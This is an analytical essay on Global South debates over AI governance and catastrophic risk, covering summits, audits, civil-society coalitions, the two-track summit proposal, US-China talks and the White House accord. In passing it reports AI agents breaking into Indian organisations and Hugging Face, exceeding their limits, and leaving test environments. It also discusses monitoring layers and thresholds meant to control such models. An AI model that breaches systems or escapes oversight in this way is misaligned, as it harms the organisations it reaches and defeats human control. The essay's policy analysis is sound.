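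Some evidence suggests that people have little power over the AI systems already in use. Galdon Clavell and Magaard (2026), in *Open Veins of AI Auditing*, found fewer than twenty published independent audits and assessments of working AI systems in ten years across Africa, Latin America, the Caribbean, South Asia and Southeast Asia, although researchers have documented 234 public-sector algorithms in Latin America alone. One audit found that a national child-welfare system that scored 3.9 million children worked in practice as a detector of poverty. In India, Amnesty International tried to audit Samagra Vedika, a Telangana state system that matches records about the same person, but could not get access to it. Galdon Clavell and Magaard work for Eticas, an organisation that carries out such audits, so they have an interest in more demand for them. Their count also leaves out unpublished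 reports, including two of their own.

These critics also complain that AI safety institutes examine only frontier models and have no tools for systems in use. This fairly describes most institutes, but the critics say richer countries have other layers of scrutiny. Their main complaint is that most of the Global South lacks these other layers, and more testing of frontier models wouldn't make that worse.

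### Whom the summit served

Alanoca and Okolo think the New Delhi summit continued the shift that began in Paris, from governance towards innovation and national AI champions. They report that Alondra Nelson, a former head of the White House science office, complained that the organisers kept civil society out of the main discussions on the day the technology chiefs attended. The dates also clashed with Lunar New Year and the start of Ramadan. Tech Policy Press' *India's AI Impact Summit Promises Little More Than Spectacle* cites an analysis of the 793 public events, which found that the government and the technical and academic bodies aligned with it held the power to set the agenda.

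Hickok, Mohan and colleagues (2026), in *Multistakeholder Promises and Power Gaps in Global AI Summits*, describe a "participation paradox", in which organisers increasingly invite civil-society groups to speak but leave them out of decisions. They credit India with giving these groups more space than earlier hosts did, and their own side event drew more than 400 people. Their most useful point for the catastrophic-risk norm is that the summits have no permanent secretariat and nobody checks whether governments and companies keep their promises from one summit to the next. This affects the safety promises from Seoul as much as the language-testing promises from New Delhi.

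AI Now argues that the governments of India, Rwanda and Nigeria are advertising their populations to AI companies as customers and sources of data. India calls itself the "use case capital" of the world, while Rwanda and Nigeria present themselves as places to scale up. AI Now cites OpenAI's programme for Indian teachers, Anthropic's work on agriculture and Google's on healthcare as signs that India is a place to adapt foreign models over which it has little control.

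Mozilla, the maker of the Firefox browser, was milder. In *Behind the Velvet Rope* (2026), its representative found nothing unusual in a host country seeking investment, and thought participants were much less "starry-eyed" about big technology companies than at earlier summits. But the representative also saw two camps, "the haves and the rest of us", and a reluctance to discuss market concentration. Mozilla denied that safety had dropped off the agenda, saying that participants had discussed harms people can already document, such as bias, online abuse and job losses. It preferred this to talk of "killer robots". Someone worried about catastrophic risk would probably see this shift in focus as a loss.

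Mozilla's preferred remedy, open-source AI, can also conflict with the norm. Once a company has published a model for anyone to download, it can't recall the copies, so any dangerous ability its tests missed remains available. This matters mainly for the most capable models.

### The missing rights language

Shashank Mohan and Jhalak Kakkar, of the Centre for Communication Governance at National Law University Delhi, wrote in Deccan Herald that the New Delhi Declaration left out the human-centric and rights-based language found in every earlier summit declaration. They also found nothing in it on linguistic diversity, gender or child safety, although India had set up an expert group on child safety before the summit. They blame these omissions on the effort to get so many governments to sign.

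Mohan and Kakkar call the text weaker because it relies on voluntary commitments, but the earlier texts did too. Campaigners lost wording they could quote back at their governments. Mohan and Kakkar also helped write the article on the participation paradox, so the two criticisms are not fully independent.

Some African observers were more favourable. Research ICT Africa's *The India AI Impact Summit established an AI governance agenda* (2026) argued that the summit's focus on development challenged the narrow agendas of earlier summits, and that participation from more than 100 countries promised wider representation.

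### Data colonialism

Many of these critics compare the AI industry to a colonial economy, in which companies take data, cheap labour and minerals from poorer countries and sell finished products back to them. The Diplomatic Insight's *The Structural Exclusion of Global South from AI Governance* argues that companies trained their models on text, images and behavioural data from billions of people without consent or payment. It adds that workers in Kenya, the Philippines and India do most of the labelling that makes the models usable, and that some of this work exposes them to disturbing material. Okolo and Raji (2026), in *The Global Majority in International AI Governance*, use "technological colonialism" to describe the dependence that results when countries have to adopt systems built for other people's conditions.

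Kant made much the same argument when he warned about Indian data. The claim about labour is the easiest to check, and the problem is the easiest to fix, since labelling companies have known employees and could pay them more. A country's data is much harder to value, because nobody can easily trace how much its text added to a model. The colonial comparison is also strained where people freely choose a foreign product, although critics reply that a few American and Chinese suppliers don't offer much choice. AI Now adds that India exports software platforms to other developing countries, so dependence also exists within the Global South.

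### The July 2026 joint statement

The most organised version of this position came from the Global Digital Justice Forum and the Global South Alliance, which issued a joint statement before the UN's first Global Dialogue on AI Governance. The Forum describes itself as a coalition of 45 organisations from the Global South, and the Alliance is a network of 26 from Africa, Asia and Latin America, according to CADE, a civil-society project. The two coalitions argued that a handful of American and Chinese companies control over 90% of the world's AI data-centre capacity and that the emerging order "lacks legitimacy". CIPESA (2026), an African digital-rights group in the Alliance, published the full text, which asks governments to:

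- end "AI extractivism", by applying the precautionary principle and agreeing minimum standards for work and the environment;
- apply "common but differentiated responsibilities", a rule from climate agreements under which all countries share a problem but richer ones owe more, so that global commitments would pay for AI infrastructure in the South;
- halt the sale and use of AI that poses a high risk to human rights, such as remote biometric recognition, social scoring, spyware and autonomous weapons, and adopt the proposed UN treaty on transnational corporations;
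- recognise each country's right to govern data for its own development, along with communities' rights over shared data;
- build public computing facilities, including a "CERN for AI" modelled on the European physics laboratory.

Several of these demands target governments in the South as well as foreign companies, because governments are major buyers of spyware and facial recognition. The coalitions differ in this from the South Centre, an organisation of developing-country governments, whose *Statement to the First Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2026) called AI "first and foremost a development issue". Both want benefits shared and object to a few countries making the decisions, but a government could back the South Centre's position without changing how it treats its own citizens.

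The coalitions did not ask for tests of frontier models, capability thresholds or any power to hold a model back. The precautionary principle could cover all of these, and might be stricter than the Seoul commitments if developers had to show that a model was safe before continuing. The joint statement, however, applies the principle to discrimination, damage to democracy and environmental harm.

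### Who takes part, and for whom

The figure critics cite most often comes from *Governing AI for Humanity*, a 2024 report by a UN expert advisory body. The report counted how many of the 193 member states were party to seven prominent AI initiatives from outside the UN. Seven countries were party to all of them, and 118, mainly in the Global South, were party to none.

The choice of initiatives shapes this result. The sample left out UNESCO's 2021 recommendation on AI ethics and two General Assembly resolutions, which nearly every country had a chance to influence. Any group with closed membership, such as the G7, would also limit how many countries could score seven out of seven. The count is better evidence of exclusion from small clubs than of exclusion from AI governance altogether. It is also out of date, because 92 countries have since endorsed the New Delhi text. *Advancing a Global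 Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2026) still used the count in November, alongside a survey of 40 countries in which only six had signed all five main international declarations and initiatives on AI safety.

Signatures are a poor measure of influence, because a government can help draft a treaty without signing it, or sign one it had little part in writing. Okolo and Raji found that, as of July 2025, none of the 16 signatories to the Council of Europe's AI convention, the first binding treaty on AI, came from what they call the Global Majority. Yet Argentina, Costa Rica, Mexico, Peru and Uruguay had helped to draft it.

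African governments' endorsements suggest that it matters who writes a text. Okolo and Raji report that 49 of the African Union's 55 members endorsed an African declaration on AI at a summit in Rwanda in April 2025. Nalwoga, writing for CIPESA, reports that only 11 African countries endorsed the New Delhi text ten months later, and that only two African heads of state attended the summit there. She suggests that India consulted African governments too little or that its agenda didn't match their priorities. Small delegations and travel costs may also explain part of the gap.

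Even if every government took part in AI governance, that would not show that they represent their publics. Natorski (2025), in *Multilateralism in the Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, argues that states still decide agendas, negotiations and implementation, despite much talk of including others. Citizens therefore depend on their own governments choosing to listen to them. The *Global Index on Responsible AI* (2026) found that only 36 of 135 countries had working arrangements for civil-society groups to take part in AI governance. Countries in the Global South scored 27 out of 100 on average, compared with 55 in the North. These scores measure laws and institutions, so they show whether people have a formal way to object, but not what they would say.

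The critics may not represent the public either. Their two coalitions have at most 71 member organisations between them, none of them elected, while Modi's government was at least elected. Quite possibly, most Indians want cheaper AI tools sooner and care much less about data sovereignty than either the coalitions or the ministry does.

### Harms that start in a foreign laboratory

The proposals of critics who put rights first are less effective against harms that start in another country. If India had banned facial recognition in public places, audited every welfare algorithm and built a public computing centre by June 2026, the AI models that American companies were testing could still have broken into Indian organisations. An audit of systems in use would have missed these models because nobody in India was using them. Local rights and local computing power would also offer very little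 protection against a biological weapon that someone designed with a foreign model.

A defender would reply that unaccountable companies cause both kinds of harm, so binding control over companies would reduce both. The two coalitions and three others made roughly this case on 31 July, after the UN meeting, in Global Network Initiative's *Civil Society Read Out Report* (2026). They asked for a precautionary approach to all AI development, safeguards before harm occurs, and liability rules that could trace harm back to a company's design choices. They also wanted governments to ban or suspend some AI systems, including those that "meaningfully enhance" chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats.

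That last item largely answers the objection. It covers much the same danger as the weapons threshold in the Seoul Ministerial Statement, and a ban would be stricter than a rule that lets a company continue once it has added safeguards. The diagnosis is shared too. Chatham House's *Can the UN close the global AI gap?* (2026) summarises a preliminary report by the UN's scientific panel on AI, which found that AI governance is largely voluntary and concentrated in companies, and that robust ways to evaluate autonomous agents are lacking.

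The reply works less well for loss of control. The coalitions want an accountable person involved when AI systems make decisions about people, which would help someone who has lost a benefit but do little about an agent that leaves its test environment. Liability also works badly for the largest harms, since no company could pay for the damage from a pandemic.

Liability could make some incidents harder to discover. The AI companies reported the intrusions in India voluntarily, and a company that expected to pay heavy damages would have a reason to keep quiet. Liability would therefore need to be backed by a legal duty to report and by inspectors who could check the company's records. The coalitions would rely on a treaty to get those inspectors into laboratories in the United States and China, but the governments best able to enforce it have the least reason to sign.

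## The case that catastrophic risk is a Global South concern

Some researchers and commentators in Africa, India and Latin America think their countries should take frontier risk seriously for their own sake. Like the critics who put rights first, they complain that a few countries and companies make the decisions. But they want to take part in AI safety work itself, through institutes that can test models and, in at least one proposal, an international agreement that could pause frontier development.

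Advocates of this view mainly argue that safety rules become legitimate and durable when those who bear the harm help write them, though they usually state only parts of this argument. In *Toward an African Agenda for AI Safety*, Segun, Adams and colleagues (2025) call African perspectives vital if the global governance of large-scale risks is to be "comprehensive and robust". At the New Delhi summit, the Kenyan technology envoy Thigo said it was "not acceptable" to exclude the part of the world that usually bears the brunt of AI, according to Digital Watch's *Towards a Safer South Launching the Global South AI Safety Research Network* (2026). In *BRICS missed the AI labs slow down warning. India should not*, published in the Indian newspaper The Pioneer, Mithun MK (2026) wrote that countries without frontier laboratories deserve a say before they absorb the disruption.

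The claim about legitimacy rests partly on fairness. If a company in California decides how much risk of an engineered pandemic is tolerable, Kenyans bear some of that risk without having agreed to it. This argument applies at least as strongly to catastrophic risk as to everyday harm, because a pandemic would cross borders.

The case also rests on local knowledge. At the summit, Rachel Sibande of the Gates Foundation gave an example from Malawi. If a pregnant woman tells a health chatbot in her own language that her waters have broken, the literal English translation is that she has thrown away water, so a model that reasons from the English could miss an emergency. A tester who worked only in English would probably never find that failure. This argument is weaker for catastrophic risk, since a pathogen works the same way everywhere. But local knowledge would still help judge how an attack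 would spread through a country's hospitals or banks, or whether a model's safeguards work in local languages.

The claim about durability has the least support. The United States helped write the Bletchley and Seoul texts, but less than a year after Seoul its vice-president told the Paris summit that he hadn't come to talk about safety. Rules that many states consider unfair can also last. The Non-Proliferation Treaty has been in force since 1970, though India never joined and tested a nuclear device in 1974. Governments seem more likely to sign up to rules they helped write, as African endorsements of their own AI declaration suggest, but it is much less clear whether they are more likely to keep them.

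### An African agenda

Segun and colleagues are 25 researchers and practitioners, several of them at the Global Center on AI Governance, which produces the *Global Index on Responsible AI*. They accept that Africans use AI less than people elsewhere, but think harm from AI could be more severe there because many African countries have fewer resources to respond. They sort the risks into the three categories of the 2025 *International AI Safety Report*: malicious use, malfunction and systemic risks.

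The paper gives the most space to malicious use. In Uganda, the police said facial-recognition cameras had helped them arrest more than 836 suspects, and activists feared the government would use the cameras against its opponents. In Ethiopia, according to the paper, deepfakes and AI-generated hate speech made ethnic conflict worse during the Tigray war. Fraudsters in Ghana use deepfakes to impersonate relatives in mobile-money scams. The paper also treats foreign influence as a safety risk, citing Huawei's plan to invest $430 million in African data centres and a $1 billion project in Kenya by Microsoft and the Emirati company G42.

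AI tools for clinics and schools could malfunction because they rely on models trained mainly on European and American data. Systemic risks include the loss of outsourced office work, which several English-speaking African countries have spent a decade trying to attract, and the dumping of old computer hardware. Only 11 African countries have national policies on electronic waste.

Very little of this is catastrophic risk. The paper divides safety risks into immediate ones and "remote" ones, which it describes as potentially catastrophic, but it says almost nothing more about the remote ones. One heading includes "loss of control", but the text under it is about drones, private military contractors and the danger that armed groups such as Boko Haram could seize AI-enabled weapons. The Seoul ministers used similar words to mean a model that evades human oversight. The paper's list of malicious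 uses omits biological weapons. The paper comes closest to the Seoul agenda when it warns that AI coding tools can find vulnerabilities and break into poorly defended government websites.

Their plan of action has five parts:

- a human-rights approach to AI safety, with legal safeguards and a role for affected communities;
- an African AI Safety Institute, which would test locally developed models and research risks in the region;
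- public education about AI, from schoolchildren to policymakers;
- an early-warning system for deepfakes and coordinated disinformation, with benchmarks in more than 25 African languages;
- an annual African Union forum on AI safety and security, with a mandate of at least ten years.

None of the five proposals sets a capability threshold or gives anyone the power to hold back a model, but two could still help with catastrophic risk. The institute is meant to obtain enough computing power to evaluate frontier models. African researchers now find such evaluations difficult because the continent hosts less than 1% of the world's supercomputers. The forum would bargain with foreign AI companies on behalf of all 55 member states, including over security safeguards. Companies would find a whole continent much harder to ignore than one small market, although the member states would first have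 to agree on what to ask for.

The institute would start from a low base. In the Global Index, only 11 of the 41 African countries assessed showed any activity on safety, accuracy and reliability. The researchers collected that data between November 2021 and November 2023, so it misses newer work, such as the African Union's 2024 AI strategy, which asks governments for rules on "advanced and complex" systems. But the measure is also generous, because a country could score well without anyone there having tested a model for dangerous abilities. Kenya was the only country with evidence in all three areas the index examines, which are government frameworks, government actions and the work of outside groups. Its evidence for government frameworks includes a digital plan that calls for a future strategy to make AI systems safe.

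### The network launched in New Delhi

On 20 February 2026, several of the same people helped launch a research network at the New Delhi summit. The event's title referred to a Global South AI Safety Research Network, but the founders launched it as the Global South Network for Trustworthy AI. The founders are Digital Futures Lab, an Indian research group; the Centre for Responsible AI at IIT Madras, an Indian university; the Global Center on AI Governance; ITS Rio, a Brazilian institute and the only founder from Latin America; and the International Innovation Corps.

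Urvashi Aneja, who runs Digital Futures Lab, explained that many countries in the Global South are unlikely to have their own safety institutes soon. Civil-society groups work close to the places where people use AI, so they can find problems that laboratory tests miss and report them to companies, governments and international bodies. She announced five projects for the coming year:

- benchmarks that measure how well models work in many languages;
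- a classification of harms to women, as a basis for a database of incidents;
- guidance for governments that buy AI systems;
- better methods of evaluation, developed with ITS Rio and applied to the effects of AI on jobs;
- tests of AI tools that give health information.

These are sensible projects, but none of them looks for the abilities that frontier developers' thresholds cover.

Thigo said that Kenya was the only Global South member of the international network of AI safety institutes, and that researchers in poorer countries mostly have to test models from the outside. He wanted them to have computing power, training in red-teaming (deliberate attempts to make a model misbehave) and an annual red-teaming exercise. He also argued that a handful of institutions should not decide which risks to measure, since whoever writes a benchmark decides what counts as safe. This applies to catastrophic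 risk too, because a government that has never tested a model for dangerous abilities will find it hard to question the thresholds that companies set.

The network is close to the Indian government. Abhishek Singh said his team had discussed the idea with Aneja months earlier, and he promised the IndiaAI Mission's support. He hoped the network would help put the New Delhi commitments into practice, including sharing usage data. These ties could give its researchers data that companies would otherwise keep private, but could also make them slower to criticise the government, which uses AI on a large scale.

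Another speaker, Amir Banifatemi of the technology company Cognizant, doubted that evaluation alone would change much. There is "no penalty of not being safe", he said, so companies won't pay enough attention. The network's plans would not create one, although its procurement advice might reduce an unsafe supplier's sales.

### ASTRA, an Indian list of AI risks

In *ASTRA*, Aggarwal, Basotia and colleagues (2026), most of them at Ashoka University, compiled a list of AI safety risks for India because they thought existing lists took little account of caste, language or public services. They collected research and news reports about AI in India, chose sectors, and listed cases of harm. For each case, they decided whether a flaw in the system's design caused the harm. They then grouped the cases by type, recorded when each risk arises, who is responsible and whether anyone intends it, and merged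 the results into one list.

The result has 37 classes of risk, and the first version concentrates on education and lending. One class covers credit models that treat the financial habits of upper-caste city dwellers as the sign of a trustworthy borrower. Another covers government tablets too old to run the AI learning app a school is supposed to use. A foreign frontier developer would be unlikely to think of either.

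The authors explicitly leave out "existential or catastrophic risks", which they call speculative in India's current circumstances. Their examples include AI systems that improve themselves and escape human oversight. They also exclude mass unemployment and the concentration of data and computing power in a few foreign countries, except where these appear as an incident in a particular Indian system. The list therefore also omits some of the rights-first critics' concerns. However, one of the 37 classes covers dangerous capabilities, such as a model that gives non-experts instructions for making harmful biological compounds.

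A first version about schools and loans can reasonably leave out runaway AI, but the paper's own definitions make the exclusion hard to justify as a general rule. The paper counts a harm as a safety risk if a new version of the AI could prevent it. The July break-in at Hugging Face would qualify, since OpenAI could presumably train its agents to stay within their limits. The paper also says that nobody can reliably estimate the likelihood of many AI failures, but that people must still assess their severity, which is an argument for keeping the most severe risks on the list.

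The omission probably results from the method, which starts from harms people have already reported, as the Indian government's planned risk assessment does. But the paper doesn't follow this method strictly. Its entry on data poisoning, in which a foreign hacking group slowly corrupts a lender's records, reads more like a scenario than a reported event. If a scenario is acceptable for lending, it should also be acceptable for loss of control.

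They published in February 2026, before that year's incidents, and intend to keep adding to the list. But they would have to look beyond the systems Indians use, because the models that broke into Indian organisations were not among those systems.

### Proposals from Indian commentators in September 2026

Mithun MK made the boldest proposal on 14 September, two days after Amodei published his essay. Leaders of BRICS, a group of large developing economies that includes Brazil, Russia, India, China and South Africa, had just met in New Delhi. In their declaration, they acknowledged the risks of AI but did not call for restraint in frontier development. Mithun MK thought India had missed its chance to raise the matter but could still act.

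He wants a pause that is "temporary and verifiable". Under his proposal, frontier companies would give independent evaluators access to their training systems and incident reports, and governments would agree on capability thresholds that trigger more testing or a temporary halt. India would open talks with the United States, China and other frontier states on a limited agreement with outside inspection and a fixed review date. The date would presumably reassure companies that the pause wouldn't become permanent, and the agreement would need inspection because the American and Chinese governments are unlikely to take each other's word.

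Most of this is already in the ministers' statement that India signed at Seoul. Mithun MK doesn't mention the statement, but India could use it to present his plan as a request that governments finish work they promised in 2024, which would be easier to defend than an entirely new demand.

He also insists that a pause must come with wider access, public computing power and systems in local languages, because otherwise it would "freeze the existing hierarchy". This seems partly mistaken, since the hierarchy would freeze only if the pause also covered companies further behind, such as Sarvam. But the demand for access is still politically useful, because it would give governments without frontier developers a reason to support the pause. He says less about why Washington or Beijing would agree.

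Other commentators that month and soon after wanted India to act on frontier risk or use the moment to regulate, without asking for a halt. Balaraman Ravindran, who heads the IIT Madras centre and sits on the UN's scientific panel on AI, blamed the rogue behaviour of AI agents on unchecked training runs. *Why India must have a plan to play with AI fire* (Ravindran and Joshi, 2026) calls for independent checks and tiered rules on what agents may access. Srinivas Padmanabhuni of AiEnsured wanted an independent regulator that could investigate incidents and delay the release of an unsafe model (Shinde, 2026, *As AI agents grow more autonomous, India faces a safety-regulation test*). He is a testing specialist, so he would probably benefit from more mandatory testing. The lawyer Prashant Mali told The Free Press Journal, in *AI Is Moving From Chatbots To Agents*, that India may not build frontier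 models but "can certainly become the victim of one".

The Hindustan Times opinion article *India must urgently get its own AI Safety Institute*, published on 1 October, argues that frontier companies are likely to settle on common standards with the approval of the leading safety institutes, while India has no way to test either the standards or the models itself. The ministry announced an institute in January 2025 and was still advertising for a director in May 2026. India could therefore take part in negotiations and still depend on other people's test results.

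### How far "safety" can stretch

People who worry mainly about catastrophic risk might suspect that "safety" is losing its meaning here. Thigo wants a Global South AI safety report with an "expansive definition" that includes bias, disinformation and damage to water supplies. Nanya Sudhir, a former UN development economist, began her Hindustan Times article *The door is open* with the resignation of an Anthropic researcher and Amodei's call to slow down, but her proposals were mostly about BRICS cooperation, financial technology and data protection. ASTRA's summary table illustrates "frontier risks" with a credit-scoring model that rejects people without explaining why.

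All of these problems are real, but defining AI safety this widely has drawbacks. A government could fund better translation for a welfare chatbot and report this as AI safety work without ever checking whether a model could help someone make a pathogen. A small institute would also tend to study what it could measure, and there is far more data on biased loans than on loss of control. A wide definition could also benefit companies, since the New Delhi commitments are much easier to keep than a promise to withhold a model.

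One reply is that "safety" has always covered more than catastrophe. Segun and colleagues took their three categories from the *International AI Safety Report*, whose first edition already covered malfunctions and effects on society. They have changed the emphasis given to each category more than the definition of safety.

Supporters could also say that a narrow definition would keep most governments away. NDTV's *India's Opening* reports that in more than 1,500 submissions made before the UN's Global Dialogue in July 2026, governments were the only group that ranked building capacity above safety. If that is right, many governments will need a reason besides safety to take part. The ranking doesn't show what the other groups meant by safety, though, and some may have meant fair lending.

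The more practical reply is that the same skills and tools serve both development and catastrophic-risk work. Staff who have learned to test a health chatbot in Swahili can learn to test whether a model refuses dangerous requests in Swahili. The same incident database can record a deepfake or an agent that has left its test environment. Business Standard's *AI safety frameworks must keep pace with rapid advances in LLM tools* reports a commercial version of this idea. AI Safety Connect, a Paris-based advocacy group, thinks India could become a testing ground for frontier models much as it became a maker of generic drugs.

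These replies mostly succeed for institutions but fail for rules. An institute can work on many kinds of harm if some of its staff test for dangerous abilities. A threshold has to name the ability that triggers it, and is useless if it could cover anything from a bioweapon to an unexplained loan refusal. Mithun MK avoids the problem by keeping restraint and access as separate parts of one bargain, so anyone could check whether each side had done its part.

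The network's multilingual benchmarks would be an easy place to put this into practice. Singh said that most models are assessed mainly in English, and if that is also true of tests for dangerous abilities, a safeguard that works in English may fail in Hindi or Yoruba. The network could add requests that test safeguards in these languages to its benchmarks and share the results privately with the companies, so they could fix failures before an attacker found them.

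## The case for a small group of frontier powers

Nicolas Miailhe co-founded AI Safety Connect, the advocacy group that thinks India could become a testing ground for frontier models. But a week before the New Delhi summit, he told Transformer he was "a bit worried" that broadening the agenda "leads to a dilution of what was started at Bletchley". He said a good consultant would tell a host with seven themes to push one, or maybe two. When the same reporter pressed Abhishek Singh on the lack of focus, Singh said he didn't know why people would say that, and called the agenda "quite wide and comprehensive".

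Miailhe worries that, because summits have only a few days and a few senior negotiators, each new subject takes some of both away from catastrophic risk. People who share this worry tend to conclude that a small group of frontier powers should handle that risk, while larger forums deal with access and development.

### Why fewer governments might agree on more

Nearly all frontier developers are American or Chinese, so the US and Chinese governments have most of the legal power to make them test their models and hold back dangerous ones. Eighty more signatures on a declaration would show wide support but wouldn't directly stop any training run.

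Secrecy is another reason to keep the group small. Lucia Velasco, an economist at the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, asked Transformer what incentive "an AI superpower" would have to discuss national security with a country far behind it in AI development. Suppose an American company found that an unreleased model could break into the software that runs power stations. The US government might warn a few allies so they could fix the software. If it told a hundred governments, somebody would probably leak the method or use it.

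Large groups also tend to produce weak texts, because every government that has to approve the wording can ask for cuts. *The Future of the AI Summit Series* (Velasco, Martinet and colleagues, 2025) warns that a summit open to all countries risks "watered-down outcomes". The warning seems right in general, but it doesn't show that the group has to be tiny, since 27 countries, including Kenya and Nigeria, backed the Seoul ministers' statement on severe-risk thresholds.

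Another argument is that if the United States and China each keep building because they expect the other to, a declaration by ninety governments would not change either expectation. A deal between the two might, if each could check that the other was keeping it.

Supporters of a small group don't usually want to close the larger forums. *What Comes After the Paris AI Summit?*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, argues that Bletchley's focus on extreme risks complemented work on benefit-sharing at the United Nations, the OECD and the G20. A summit that also takes up benefit-sharing may duplicate that work and leave frontier risk without a forum of its own.

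### The two-track proposal

Shortly before the Paris summit, Velasco and 29 co-authors published the most detailed plan for a smaller group. The co-authors include Miailhe, Yoshua Bengio, two researchers at Google DeepMind, several Chinese scholars and Henry de Zoete, who led the British government's work on Bletchley. Not all of them agree with every recommendation.

They propose keeping the annual summit but splitting it into two tracks. Track 1 would cover the governance of "advanced AI", meaning systems at least as capable as the most powerful ones today, and Track 2 would cover how AI can serve the public interest.

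| | Track 1 | Track 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Who takes part | A core group of governments, with leading AI companies as members or observers | Other countries that the host invites or the core group proposes |
| Subject | Cross-border risks, compatible regulation and strategic questions about advanced AI | Public benefits of AI and its wider effects on society |
| Who sets the agenda | A steering committee of Track 1 members | The host government |
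| Main product | Political declarations | Other initiatives, which the host can shape |

Membership in Track 1 could depend on a country's AI capabilities, legal authority over leading developers, concentration of expert talent, and regulation. Velasco and colleagues suggest 16 members on that basis: Australia, Canada, China, the EU, France, Germany, India, Italy, Japan, the Netherlands, Singapore, Spain, South Korea, the United Arab Emirates, the UK and the United States. They propose reviewing the criteria periodically, so other countries could join later.

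The same steering committee would connect the two tracks. It would keep a multi-year roadmap, and the past, present and next hosts would plan together so that one government could not drop its predecessor's work. A small permanent staff would keep the records. Ministers and technical experts from the core group would also meet between summits to check progress on earlier promises. The organisers would share information with the UN, partly to gain legitimacy, and with the international network of AI safety institutes. They would have to limit their reliance on the network, because China was not a member.

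Much of this existed informally at Bletchley. A larger group of governments met on the first day, and a smaller group of leaders met on the second and agreed to a separate statement on safety testing. The proposal would make that division permanent and give the larger meeting a different subject.

The offer is fairly generous to India, which would have a seat in Track 1 and could bid to host. Under it, India could have held nearly all of its February 2026 programme in Track 2 while a core group met separately on thresholds.

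Other developing countries would get much less. None of the 16 suggested members is in Africa or Latin America. That leaves out Kenya, which belongs to the network of safety institutes, and Brazil, which co-chaired the New Delhi working group on safe and trusted AI. The paper also recommends rotating the summit among regions, with Track 1 countries in each region bidding to host. With the suggested list, no country in Africa or Latin America could host it.

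Velasco's argument about secrecy also counts against a group of 16. The US government has little reason to describe a rogue model to Spain, and even less to China, which would also be a member. Pairs of close allies would probably still share the most sensitive information between themselves. Track 1 seems better suited to agreeing on thresholds and test methods, which governments can discuss without revealing any model's abilities.

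### The US–China dialogue

Frontier powers came closest to a deal in May 2026, when Trump and the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, agreed in Beijing to a new round of talks on AI safety. Chow (2026) reported in *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* that former US officials thought Washington would gain from the talks by learning about China's advances, risks and vulnerabilities.

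After a second meeting in September, the White House announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" with China on the risks and benefits of AI, which the Trump administration prefers to call "super intelligence." Berkowitz (2026) reported in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that the dialogue was to meet by November. The White House also announced a separate channel for communicating about serious AI incidents to keep them from escalating. It gave no starting date for the channel and didn't specify which incidents would count or what each side would disclose, according to *ΗΠΑ και Κίνα συμφώνησαν σε κανάλι επικοινωνίας για περιστατικά ΤΝ* (2026), from the Greek outlet InfoCom. China called the dialogue an "important pathway" for advancing AI, The Express Tribune (2026) reported in *China says dialogue with US ‘important pathway’ for advancing AI*.

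On 10 November, US treasury secretary Scott Bessent said he expected the United States and China to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgment in command, but added that "we should harbor no illusions" about their differences (The Straits Times, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026). A week later, nobody had said publicly who would staff the channel or what would follow an alert (EconoTimes, *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear*, 2026).

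Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day Bessent announced that they had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions made with AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). That would be a fairly important limit on how armies use AI, but it would not restrict what developers build. Neither government put it in a written statement after the talks, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. Trump also spoke of "joint guardrails" without giving details.

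So far, the two governments have committed to talk and to warn each other. They have not set a capability threshold, and neither has promised to make a company hold back a model. Paul Triolo, a consultant who follows Chinese technology policy, explained in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* that before the warnings can work, each government would need a system requiring its own companies to report serious incidents. The two would then have to agree on how serious an incident must be before one tells the other.

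A working channel would still be useful. If an American AI agent accidentally broke into a Chinese hospital's computers, a quick explanation might stop Chinese officials from treating it as an attack. But an alert comes after a model has done something wrong, and thresholds are meant to stop a company from reaching that point.

VOA also reported that Chris McGuire, a former US National Security Council official, thinks September's limited results may be close to the most the relationship allows. The United States leads in AI, he said, but China is close enough to believe it can catch up. If he is right, limiting talks to the two governments doesn't remove the main obstacle, which is the competition between them.

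### The White House accord

Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September with the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, xAI and Nvidia and the president of OpenAI. Microsoft's chief executive and Amazon's founder attended but didn't sign, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*. The accord is one page long and asks each company for four layers of control:

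- monitoring of its models' abilities and behaviour during training and deployment, especially in cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats, with controls to stop the models hacking into systems in unintended ways;
- an internal team that checks whether the monitoring works and makes sure problems are fixed;
- an independent outside auditor or evaluator;
- an independent committee of the board that receives reports from all of these people and sees that the company acts on them.

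The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set standards. Business Standard's *US AI accord* explains that they did not agree on a common auditor or testing method, so each can choose its own. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but nobody can enforce it in court. The signatories did accept that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations" (quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders*, 2026).

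Suppose an auditor found that a company's monitoring had missed an agent leaving its test environment. The auditor would tell the board committee, and the committee would have to make sure the company fixed the problem. None of the four layers would require the company to stop training in the meantime, tell the government or warn the owners of the computers the agent had reached.

The promises sixteen companies made at Seoul are stronger than the accord on the central point, because they include thresholds and a commitment to hold back a model that exceeds them. The accord has neither, but it is firmer about outside checks and makes a board committee responsible for the result. The Seoul text asked companies only to consider external evaluations where appropriate. But companies accepted Seoul's tougher limits at a summit that included developing countries and Chinese and Emirati firms.

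Neither arrangement is a fair test of the two-track proposal, because the dialogue involves two governments, the accord involves one government and six companies, and both were less than two months old when Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen. Still, they are the best available evidence on whether a small group makes stronger promises, and so far neither has produced them.

### Whether the core states want limits

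A core group can agree on restraint only if its members want it. In the interview where he announced the military understanding with China, Bessent said of the AI race, "We must stay ahead" (Frudd, 2026, *Bessent*). He also called Chinese models dangerous and said the best defence was for American laboratories to remain at the frontier. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department had restricted remote access to certain advanced chips, over Chinese objections, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). By the end of September, 28 countries had endorsed a Finnish and Norwegian call for control of frontier models, but neither the United States nor China had.

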